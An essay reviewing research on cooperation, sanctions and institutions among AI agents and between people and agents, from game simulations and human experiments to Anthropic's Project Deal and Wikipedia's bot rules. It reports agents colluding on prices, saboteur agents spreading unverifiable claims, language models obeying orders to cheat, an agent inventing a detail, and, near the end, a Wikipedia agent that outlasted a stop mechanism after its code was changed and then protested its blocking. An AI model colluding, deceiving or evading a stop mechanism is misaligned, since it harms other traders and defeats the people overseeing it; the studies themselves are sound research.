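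Group size is a bigger worry for markets that may hold millions of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three small commercial models to be either selfish or public-spirited and had them write strategies for three games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-earning users. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended between 57% and 91%, depending on the game, while groups of 64 ended between 4% and 23%.

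In a group of four, chance sometimes puts public-spirited agents together, and they earn enough for others to copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64. The agents could not talk, recognise one another or impose penalties, so the results describe a large population without institutions. The simulated users added to the pressure towards selfishness by switching to whatever earned the most. Better-behaved models would not remove that pressure if owners could still tell their agents to be selfish.

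### Rewards and punishments between agents

In laboratory experiments, people spent their own money to punish free-riders and usually gave more when others could punish them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether AI agents would do the same. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and one without, as participants did in Gürerk's 2006 study, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to give to a project that multiplied the total by 1.6 and shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

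On average, conventional models gave 69% to 94% of their tokens, while models trained to reason at length before answering gave 27% to 63%. The model o1-mini gave the least. It chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. In one explanation, it wrote that giving nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could punish it.

All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished about five times for every three rewards. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, so a group that already cooperates is right to prefer rewards. But the conventional models never had to deal with a determined free-rider, because none of their copies behaved like one, so a marketplace full of strangers' agents would be a harder test.

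These results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes agents selfish. The experiments date from early 2025, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for two of the five reasoning versions. In Rehm's fishery, longer reasoning helped newer models avoid starvation, but the more capable Sol exploited its members more readily than Luna did. The effect of extra reasoning probably depends on the game and on how the developer trained the model.

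Punishment had no benefit in a study of older models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 play the four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues had used in 16 cities. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Who drew more punishment |
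|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | No clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

In the human experiments that Teo used as a benchmark, people contributed about three tokens in the last round without punishment and about twelve more with it. They had more room to improve than the models did, but the largest model gave only eight tokens and still did not respond to punishment.

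Three of the six model sizes punished generous agents more, much as some of the students in Muscat and Athens had. Revenge, a likely motive among people, does not explain the agents' behaviour, because agents that lost tokens to punishment in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. Two of the three sizes also targeted high contributors in the first round, before there was any punishment to avenge. Changing the word "punishment" to "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that the pattern of targeting was unstable, and the software counted any answer it could not read as no punishment. The safer finding is that none of the models gave more under the threat of punishment. If an agent does not adjust to penalties during a task, the penalties can deter only its principal, who has to learn of them and change the agent's instructions.

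### A monitor against collusion

Cooperation among agents can also harm everyone else. For example, when two sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Ostrom's principles help members of a group work together, so on their own they would work as well for a cartel as for a fishery.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of AI-run companies that repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. The companies could push up prices without exchanging messages if each left some of the products to the other. With no rules against collusion, it was severe in 50% of the 90 runs. Writing a ban into the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

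A monitor cut severe collusion to five of 90 runs (5.6%). The monitor was a fixed program that compared public market results with published rules. When signs of collusion continued, it raised the penalties step by step, and it gave companies a way to return to good standing. It also kept an append-only log so that an auditor could check its decisions later. It changed what companies earned without altering their decisions. Some of the pairs combined models from different developers, which makes the result more useful than one from copies of a single model.

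These conditions favoured the monitor. It could see all the evidence it needed in the market's results, and the companies had no court where they could challenge its findings and could not move to a market without a monitor. It resembled the watermaster in Los Angeles, but it could also impose fines. Comparing a ban with a monitor is still informative, because today's marketplaces and model developers can easily put a rule in an agent's instructions and may be tempted to do nothing more.

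### Eight ways to run a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares the monitor with several other institutions in one simulated market. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed. Each agent bartered with a limited set of neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to care only about its own point total.

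The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, after which nearly half of all traders were cheats. The agents could talk in every run, and every run except the baseline added one institution. The figures are the points an average honest agent gained.

| Institution | How it worked | Rounds 1–50, no cheats added | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
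|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software carried out a trade if both sides handed it over | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents could cut ties and seek new ones, with public reputation scores to guide them | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Monitor | Warnings, rising fines, then suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | No further institution | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Both sides signed terms with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
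| Reputation | Everyone saw a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint cost 1; a guilty trader paid 5, of which the victim got 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | An agent paid 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Peer punishment came last. Ng and Shen blame agents that left punishment to others, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone. It did much worse from the start, before any programmed cheats had joined, so either the agents' punishments destroyed value or the threat of punishment discouraged trade.

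The court did little better. Complainants had to pay a fee and risked a 2-point fine if the complaint failed, so few cheats faced a case. Ostrom's principle calls for quick, cheap ways to resolve disputes, and this court was not cheap when a typical unit of goods was worth only 3 points. The result is stronger evidence against charging for complaints than against courts.

The monitor, which Ng and Shen adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, is the closest these simulations come to graduated sanctions. It checked each agent's last five rounds for signs such as cheating in more than 40% of trades, or cheating the same partner three times. An offender first got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. After two clean rounds, the offender moved back down the scale. In the last 50 rounds, when cheats were most common, honest agents gained 13% more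 with the monitor than with talk alone. The monitor also produced the most equal gains of any institution. But neither team compared rising penalties with a flat one, so the advantage may come from having a monitor, whether or not its penalties rise.

In the best arrangement, called "mediation", both sides could hand a trade to software that carried out the terms, so neither could cheat. Despite the name, the software did not help them reach an agreement. It worked much like the marketplace holding the £48 until the buyer in Leeds has checked the motor. It was free to use, and agents chose it for 58% of their trades. In the simulation, though, goods are always what the seller says they are. In a real trade, software that can guarantee a parcel's delivery still cannot check whether the motor inside fits a 1970s sewing machine.

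Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with AI saboteurs and tried to break the mediated market. Their most effective saboteurs combined verifiable facts about real trades with unverifiable claims about motives. For example, one might tell a trader that its partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent many tempting offers that they never intended to honour. Honest agents' gains fell by 13%, and over the first 50 rounds of the attack they traded 28.5% less with one another. Any system that depends on traders passing on news, as Greif thought the Maghribi traders' did, would be vulnerable to the same kind of unverifiable claims.

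Each arrangement had only one run, so the ranking is tentative. Honest agents' gains rose from 1,556 to 1,773 when the first and crudest saboteurs were present. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs added business to the market, but the rise could equally be ordinary variation between runs. In that case, the 79-point gap between the monitor and talk alone means very little. The gap of more than 500 points between talk alone and peer punishment is harder to attribute to such variation.

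### Agents that write their own rules

In all these markets, the researchers chose the institution. Ostrom's principles also include giving people a say in the rules that affect them, and two experiments let agents write the rules.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) ran simulations in which six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B started without any rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the agents adopted changes by majority vote. The researchers ran a public goods game, a trading game and a game of gathering materials on a grid ten times each. In none of the 30 runs did an agent propose that agents pay to punish one another. The agents did adopt penalties in 29 runs, such as a 5% deduction for giving too little, but they wrote these rules as though some authority would collect the money, and the games had no such authority.

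The team also ran an automated search that tested sets of rules, then kept and revised those that scored well. For the public goods game, one of its best sets required agents to give all ten tokens every round, to spend one token punishing a player who had given less, and to announce that they would give everything. Groups using rules from the search scored 0.47, against a practical maximum of about 0.6. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups without rules scored 0.34.

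In Niranjani and colleagues' game, the software eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that spent tokens on punishing others put its own place at risk. That risk may be a simpler reason for agents to avoid sanctions than the one the researchers propose, which is that self-governing agents are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. It is also doubtful that punishment produced the higher score. The detailed results record no tokens spent on punishment in any run of the public goods game, and agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to give everything.

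The rules from the search did worst when conditions changed. In one variation, every token that agents put into the common project shrank to three-quarters of a token, so giving was a waste. The fixed rules still made agents give everything and scored 0.48. Agents that wrote their own rules could see that the game was different and scored 0.54. This is a small piece of evidence that two of Ostrom's principles, rules that fit local conditions and a say for those affected, matter among AI agents too. In the trading game, neither method improved on having no rules.

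Rehm let the five agents in the fishery make binding laws. After each catch, the agents could discuss and propose laws, which they wrote as short computer programs. Software tested each proposed law on a copy of the fishery and showed the voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approved, the law took effect in that round and every later one. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another, or remove a member from the group.

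| Fishery | Lasting yield by the end, against 35 needed | Runs without starvation, no lawmaking | Runs without starvation, with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Just enough over the whole game | 32.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Too little for five | 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

When fish were plentiful, survival was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if lawmaking made no difference, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. The benefit is therefore likely but far from certain. Self-government had no clear benefit in either of the harsher fisheries.

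When the lake could not feed five, the agents had to remove someone early or let someone starve. Across all three fisheries, 17% of proposed laws would have immediately removed a named agent, but only 1.6% of those passed. Support depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm took one such law and changed only when the removal would happen. The law received 8% of votes when the summary named the agent who would go at once, and 55% when the removal would come in some later crisis and the summary named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not misunderstood. People also find it easier to approve a harsh rule before they know whom it will affect, which is one reason to settle penalties in advance.

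Saving resources worked better than choosing whom to sacrifice. When the group began with 100 units in a shared treasury, 11 of 40 runs avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Longer reasoning before each decision also led to 11 successes, but all of those groups removed members to survive. When a single agent could pass laws without a vote, only six runs succeeded. That agent had less power than Borah's kings because it could not take the whole catch.

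In one of Rehm's tests, the researchers' software added a sentence to the ballot saying that removal required a documented breach, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law in question provided. Support for removing another agent dropped by 28 points. A sentence saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. The agents seemed to respond more strongly to procedure than to the harm, which is encouraging if we want them to respect due process.

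But a single sentence in the prompt could shift the agents' behavior just as easily in other directions. Under severe scarcity, agents reminded of their duty to the community accepted their own removal in 91% of votes, compared with 2.5% for agents reminded to look after themselves. In a real market, each principal writes its own agent's instructions, so it could probably keep its agent from accepting a penalty by adding one line.

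### Stakes, copies and the hidden arbiter

Nobody gained or lost anything in these simulations. The students in the laboratory experiments kept what they earned, but a model cannot spend the tokens it wins and acts for nobody who would complain about a loss. An agent may therefore cooperate or exploit others only because its instructions, or stories in its training data that resemble the game, suggest it.

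Most of the runs also used copies of a single model. Copies are likely to succeed or fail together, which may be why results for a given model are often so lopsided. Willis and colleagues mixed three models, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had some companies compete against a different developer's model, but these populations were still much more uniform than a market where thousands of owners have each written their own instructions.

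Here too, the software that ran each game was in effect a common arbiter. It collected the fines, carried out the mediated trades and suspended offenders, and no agent could refuse or appeal. In Rehm's fishery it also sent back any law that created money from nothing or set catch limits so low that agents would have to go hungry.

The groups that wrote penalties in the study by Niranjani and colleagues are the exception, because nothing enforced their rules. They still did a little better in the public goods game than groups without rules, but the software had copied each new rule into every agent's instructions, under a heading that presented it as a guide to behaviour. A stranger's agent would receive the rules this way only if its owner agreed, and the written ban on collusion shows that instructions alone may fail when agents gain by breaking them.

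Ng and Shen tested each of their institutions separately, so their court never handled a trader whom the monitor had already fined. None of the other simulations gave two authorities power over the same dispute either, so this research does not yet cover a case where a marketplace and a bank reach opposite decisions about a £48 motor.

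## Experiments in which people and machines deal with each other

Only a few experiments have put people and machines into the same game, and most test whether people treat a partner differently once they know it is a machine. Disclosure matters for monitoring because someone who doesn't know that the other side is an agent cannot ask who its principal is or warn others about agents like it. But if disclosure makes people less willing to cooperate, a rule requiring it would increase the need for sanctions as well as make them possible.

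### Early bots and the cost of disclosure

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with people over many rounds when their interests partly conflict. They compared 25 existing algorithms, and the best, called S++, worked well with copies of itself. When they paired it with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people did poorly too. They then let the players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages were not binding, but they doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the machine. The screen hid who the partner was, and many players could not tell whether it was a person or a machine.

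In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how people behave when they know their partner is a machine. Their 698 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Each participant played at least 50 rounds with either a person or the algorithm S++, without exchanging messages. The researchers told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and misled the rest.

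Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with other people. But believing that the partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. This prejudice persisted throughout the game, even though the bots were better than people at sustaining cooperation. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a human made no difference. The prejudice may have been partly self-fulfilling, because S++ lowered its expectations when people defected and then became less likely to try for cooperation.

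### ChatGPT as a stand-in

This reluctance persists with language models. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. That player still received the money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT harshly also hurt a person.

| What people did | When the other person decided | When ChatGPT decided for that person |
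|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt, where it pays to cooperate if the other side does | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a game of matching choices | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People offered about 6% less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, would decide whether to accept. Each participant answered for both a human and a machine decision-maker, which may have exaggerated the difference.

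People who could not tell whether their partner had used ChatGPT treated the partner much like a human, although they expected many partners to use it. Players also handed more decisions to ChatGPT when nobody would find out, 41% compared with 38%. The difference is small, but it suggests that some owners will not disclose their agents if they can avoid it, so disclosure probably has to be compulsory.

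The reluctance varies by country. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated with 49% of human partners and 36% of AI partners in a prisoner's dilemma, while the rates in Japan were 41% and 42%. Disclosing whom the agent works for may reduce it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that people's concern for fairness mostly vanished when nobody received the machine's earnings, but many people treated a machine fairly when a human would get the money. Dvorak's participants already knew that a person would be paid, so disclosure would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

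### Learning which partners to trust

People can overcome their suspicion of AI if they have a chance to compare it with human partners. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were people and half were bots running GPT-4o.

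On average, the bots returned 19 points and the people returned 11. The bots also wrote messages more than twice as long, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would nearly always have found a bot when there was one. When Jiang and colleagues hid which candidates were bots, selectors missed this. They chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%, and attributed some of the bots' higher returns to the human candidates. They made the best available choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups made up only of people. When selectors could see which candidates were bots, they avoided them at first, then came to prefer them after learning that bots returned more.

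In the 2019 experiment, each participant had a single partner and nothing to compare it with, which may be why its result seems to contradict this one. The GPT-4o bots were also far more generous than the people, perhaps because no owner had told them to make money. Agents that bargain for their owners may give people less reason to change their minds. If such agents cheat, hiding that they are machines could do more damage than it did here, because people might blame honest human sellers for what the agents did.

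Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that, from the start, people cooperated with "fair" AI agents about as often as with other people. The 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner each round. In the main version, everyone knew whether their partner was a machine. Some agents were selfish, some always tried to help, and the fair ones balanced their own interest against the common one while slightly favouring their own. People cooperated less with both the selfish and the helpful agents. The helpful agents kept every promise, and some people exploited them.

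An agent that tolerates anything is therefore a poor choice for an owner, even among fairly decent people. The fair agents sometimes broke promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. Building agents that break their word on that basis would be rash, since the three types also differed in other ways. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* points to a more acceptable way to be firm. A partner that copied the other player's last move won more cooperation than one that moved at random, whether it was labelled a bot or a human.

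Although cooperation was equal, people who had agreed to cooperate broke their word more often with every type of agent, including the fair one, than with another person. In a marketplace that relies on informal promises, people may therefore be less likely to keep promises made to agents than those made to other people.

### Punishment and reputation in mixed groups

Punishment usually raises contributions among people, but Teo found no such gain among AI agents. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on punishment in supposedly mixed groups. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that the other three were machines, so any difference in behaviour had to come from that belief.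 The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for how much less those participants gave.

| What players could see and do | Shortfall with supposed machines, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See it and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See it and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See it and do either | No clear gap (−1.5 to 2.3) |

Punishment raised contributions by about the same amount with either kind of partner, so the gap remained. Players punished in only 2% to 4% of possible cases, which suggests that contributions rose mainly because of the threat. The gap closed when players could both reward and punish, perhaps because of how people responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, players who received several from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing what they could get away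 with. They did not do this when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the data and present it as exploratory.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to sanctions they think come from a machine, but not that machines respond to sanctions from people, because every supposed machine was a person who could worry about being punished. The other experiments here that used language models also gave people no separate power to fine an AI agent. The closest case is the money-dividing game in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, where refusing an offer costs both sides money. People demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human, so they were at least as willing to give up money to reject an unfair offer from a machine. When they rejected an offer, the person ChatGPT was acting for lost the money, and a penalty on an agent would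 need to work the same way.

Labels can also make little or no difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Some groups thought the bot was a person and others knew it was an AI. Any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people had nothing to react to because they saw only the group's total.

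That cannot be the whole explanation, since a gap appeared in the experiment by Makovi and colleagues even when players saw only totals. But it appeared only when people thought all three partners were machines, not when they thought one or two were. The share of machines in a group may therefore matter as much as what people can see. In any case, showing only totals would be a poor way to protect cooperation, because people cannot sanction free-riders they cannot identify.

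Reputation has similar problems. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) arranged 2,192 people in rings of two people and two bots. Each player could give up to 10 tokens to the next player after seeing how much that player had given someone else. The bots gave as much as they had seen the recipient give. People who knew bots were present gave about half a token less on average, and the shortfall came mainly from people giving to a bot.

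In a second experiment, people were less willing to help bots, even those with a record of helping others, and less inclined to reward a person for helping a bot. So a good record may be worth less to an agent than to a human trader. If so, losing it is also a weaker penalty, which strengthens the case for deposits.

Agents that enforce rules may have trouble earning trust. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that bots gained less trust than people did by helping others and by punishing those who refused to help. People were partly unsure what the norms were, and Harrell and Traeger note that telling them how widely others shared a norm could reduce the difference. This modestly supports publishing the rules of a mixed marketplace and involving its users in writing them.

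### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask their own agents to do. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
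|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second study that let people choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The figure for the dial may overstate how dishonest people were, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the general pattern is worrying for agents given broad goals. If the repairer in Porto told a listing agent only to sell as many motors as possible, it might claim that they fit more machines than they do, and he could sincerely say that he had never asked for that.

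Instructions in ordinary language led to less cheating than the dial did. About a quarter of 390 people asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between instructions meant for a human and those meant for a machine. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans.

Humans and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an employee who won't falsify a report is an unofficial check inside the firm, and an owner who switches to an obedient agent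 loses it.

Köbis and colleagues also tested reminders to be honest. General appeals to fairness had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best at the end of the user's own instructions, which the owner writes and a marketplace normally cannot change. Outside authorities therefore have to monitor results, and an owner should not escape a penalty just because nobody can find an order to cheat. Written instructions to machines may leave more evidence than spoken instructions to an employee, which is a good reason to keep the record of owners' goals that Almeida and colleagues propose.

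Blaming a machine for selfish behaviour may do little to protect people from punishment by others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish behaviour about equally whether an AI or a human had advised it.

### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings instead of games. For a week in December 2025, the company ran a classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again.

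The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, mentioned moving into a new home, which it seems to have invented. That was harmless, but an invented detail in a listing for a motor can easily lead to a dispute.

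Anthropic also compared two models without telling the participants. It ran the same market four times. In two runs, including the only one whose deals were carried out, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's disadvantages were therefore observed only in simulated sales, and nobody lost money by having it.

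People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so owners could not make up for a weaker model that way.

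The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between deals by Opus and deals by Haiku. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Complaints in both directions could have cancelled out in these averages. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, only 17 preferred what Opus had got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. This sample is too small to prove that nobody noticed, although the participants saw the results of all four runs side by side, far more than a real customer would see.

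This is a serious problem for any system that relies on complaints. The seller who got $38 for the bike had no reason to complain, because in an ordinary market the $65 sale would never have happened. An agent's owner cannot see the deal a better agent would have made, whereas Valencia's farmers could see whose gate was open. Anthropic found the gap because it had assigned the models at random and could compare hundreds of sales. A marketplace could do something similar by sending in test agents or by publishing the prices different models get for similar goods.

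Better bargaining breaks no rule, so fines would be the wrong response to this gap. But complaints would be just as unlikely to reveal an agent that secretly took a commission for steering its owner to more expensive goods, and a penalty would make sense in that case.

All the traders worked for Anthropic, which also ran the software, wrote the agents' instructions from the interviews, paid out the balances, and could have settled any dispute. The traders also had reputations to protect, and one asked for a gentle negotiator because it would be dealing with coworkers. In Reid and colleagues' terms, this was singular governance, with one organisation in charge of every agent. Unlike the woman in Leeds, the snowboard's buyer could have complained to the seller at work or gone to their shared employer if the board had turned out to be broken.

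## Older software agents on Wikipedia, in email and on stock exchanges

Anthropic's market lasted a week and involved only colleagues. Wikipedia editors, mail server operators and stock traders have dealt with fast software for decades, among strangers and sometimes with heavy losses. Most of that software was far simpler than today's AI agents. Wikipedia has a single host, the Wikimedia Foundation, and stock exchanges answer to government regulators. Email has neither, so it is the best guide of the three to a population without a common arbiter.

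### How Wikipedia licenses its bots

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit from their own accounts, for example to repair links or undo vandalism. On the English-language edition, a bot's operator needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator applies separately for each task, describes exactly what the bot will do, and shows that other editors want it done. The group usually allows a short trial first, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.

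Wikipedia bots should run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to check the results, and should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. An approved bot's account gets a "flag" that lifts some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes, so editors watch a bot most closely before it is approved.

Each bot's page must identify its operator's account, and the operator is responsible for any damage the bot does. The operator needs a good record as an editor but doesn't have to make their legal name public. This is close to what Friedman and Resnick wanted from online names, because an account with years of good work behind it is hard to replace.

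An editor who sees a bot going wrong normally writes to the operator first, or uses the stop button that many bots have. If that fails, any administrator can block the bot. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) reports that the English edition had about 1,250 administrators at the time. Appeals go to a public noticeboard, where editors can restore an approval, revoke it or attach conditions. The Bot Approvals Group has no power over operators. Complaints about an operator go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures, and the hardest cases reach its elected Arbitration Committee.

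Other language editions can make their own bot rules, so a large job may need many approvals. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed links that other bots had added, because a new central database had made them unnecessary. It undid 146,614 of those bots' edits to the English edition in 20 days. The English committee had approved the task within two days, and the operator also got permission from other editions and kept a public page showing where the bot would run. Polycentric governance worked well here, though every edition used the same host and the operator wanted everyone's consent.

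### Whether the bots fought

Addbot's work on Wikipedia could look destructive to someone who saw only the edit records. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied such records from 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this probably happened because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

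Geiger and Halfaker examined what the bots were doing. When an editor renames an article, for instance, a bot updates the pages that point to the old title. If another editor later restores the old title, a second bot changes those pages back. The second bot's edits count as reverts of the first bot's, although both bots did the same job correctly and any disagreement was between the two editors. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of reverts between bots were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

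The second interpretation is more convincing. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves found that most of the reverts involved links between language editions, and they thought the conflict had ended once the central database took over those links. Geiger and Halfaker were not neutral, since both were long-standing Wikipedia volunteers who had worked for its foundation. They also relied on the bots' own descriptions of their edits to sort most of the reverts. But they checked samples of the actual changes and published their data.

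The few real conflicts show how long people took to notice them. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the longer form. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone told Mathbot's developer, who fixed the problem.

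In July 2016 a bug made the Wikipedia bot CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots made 396 reverts across 15 pages, including 41 in four days on one page. CyberBot II's edit summaries described each deletion as a rescue, so anyone who read only the summaries would have missed the problem. The bot's developer switched it off soon after editors complained.

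Another conflict came from inconsistent instructions. An administrator told one bot to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to replace the shorter name on a page that a second bot took its instructions from. The bots undid each other's work until the second bot's developer noticed. AI agents that follow the rules of two marketplaces could get into a similar loop without any bad intent.

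Human disagreements about bots took longer to resolve. Editors took two months and 17,500 words to decide which pages Mathbot's lists should link to. They can deliberate this slowly because Wikipedia's bots have a speed limit and anyone can reverse an edit. Marketplace payments are harder to reverse once the seller has spent the money.

### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

These rules assume that a troublesome bot is fast and that its operator will apply for permission. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles at a human pace. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of AI writing. When they asked, the account replied that it was an agent built on Claude. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude and stop the agent, and the agent went quiet. Another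 editor blocked the account.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. About a week later, the agent used that page to answer a question about its purpose and gave what it said was its operator's full name. An editor tried the stopping string again, but it failed. The editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint that the string was harassment, and asked for an uninvolved editor to file it formally because it couldn't do so while blocked. It soon lost access to the discussion page too.

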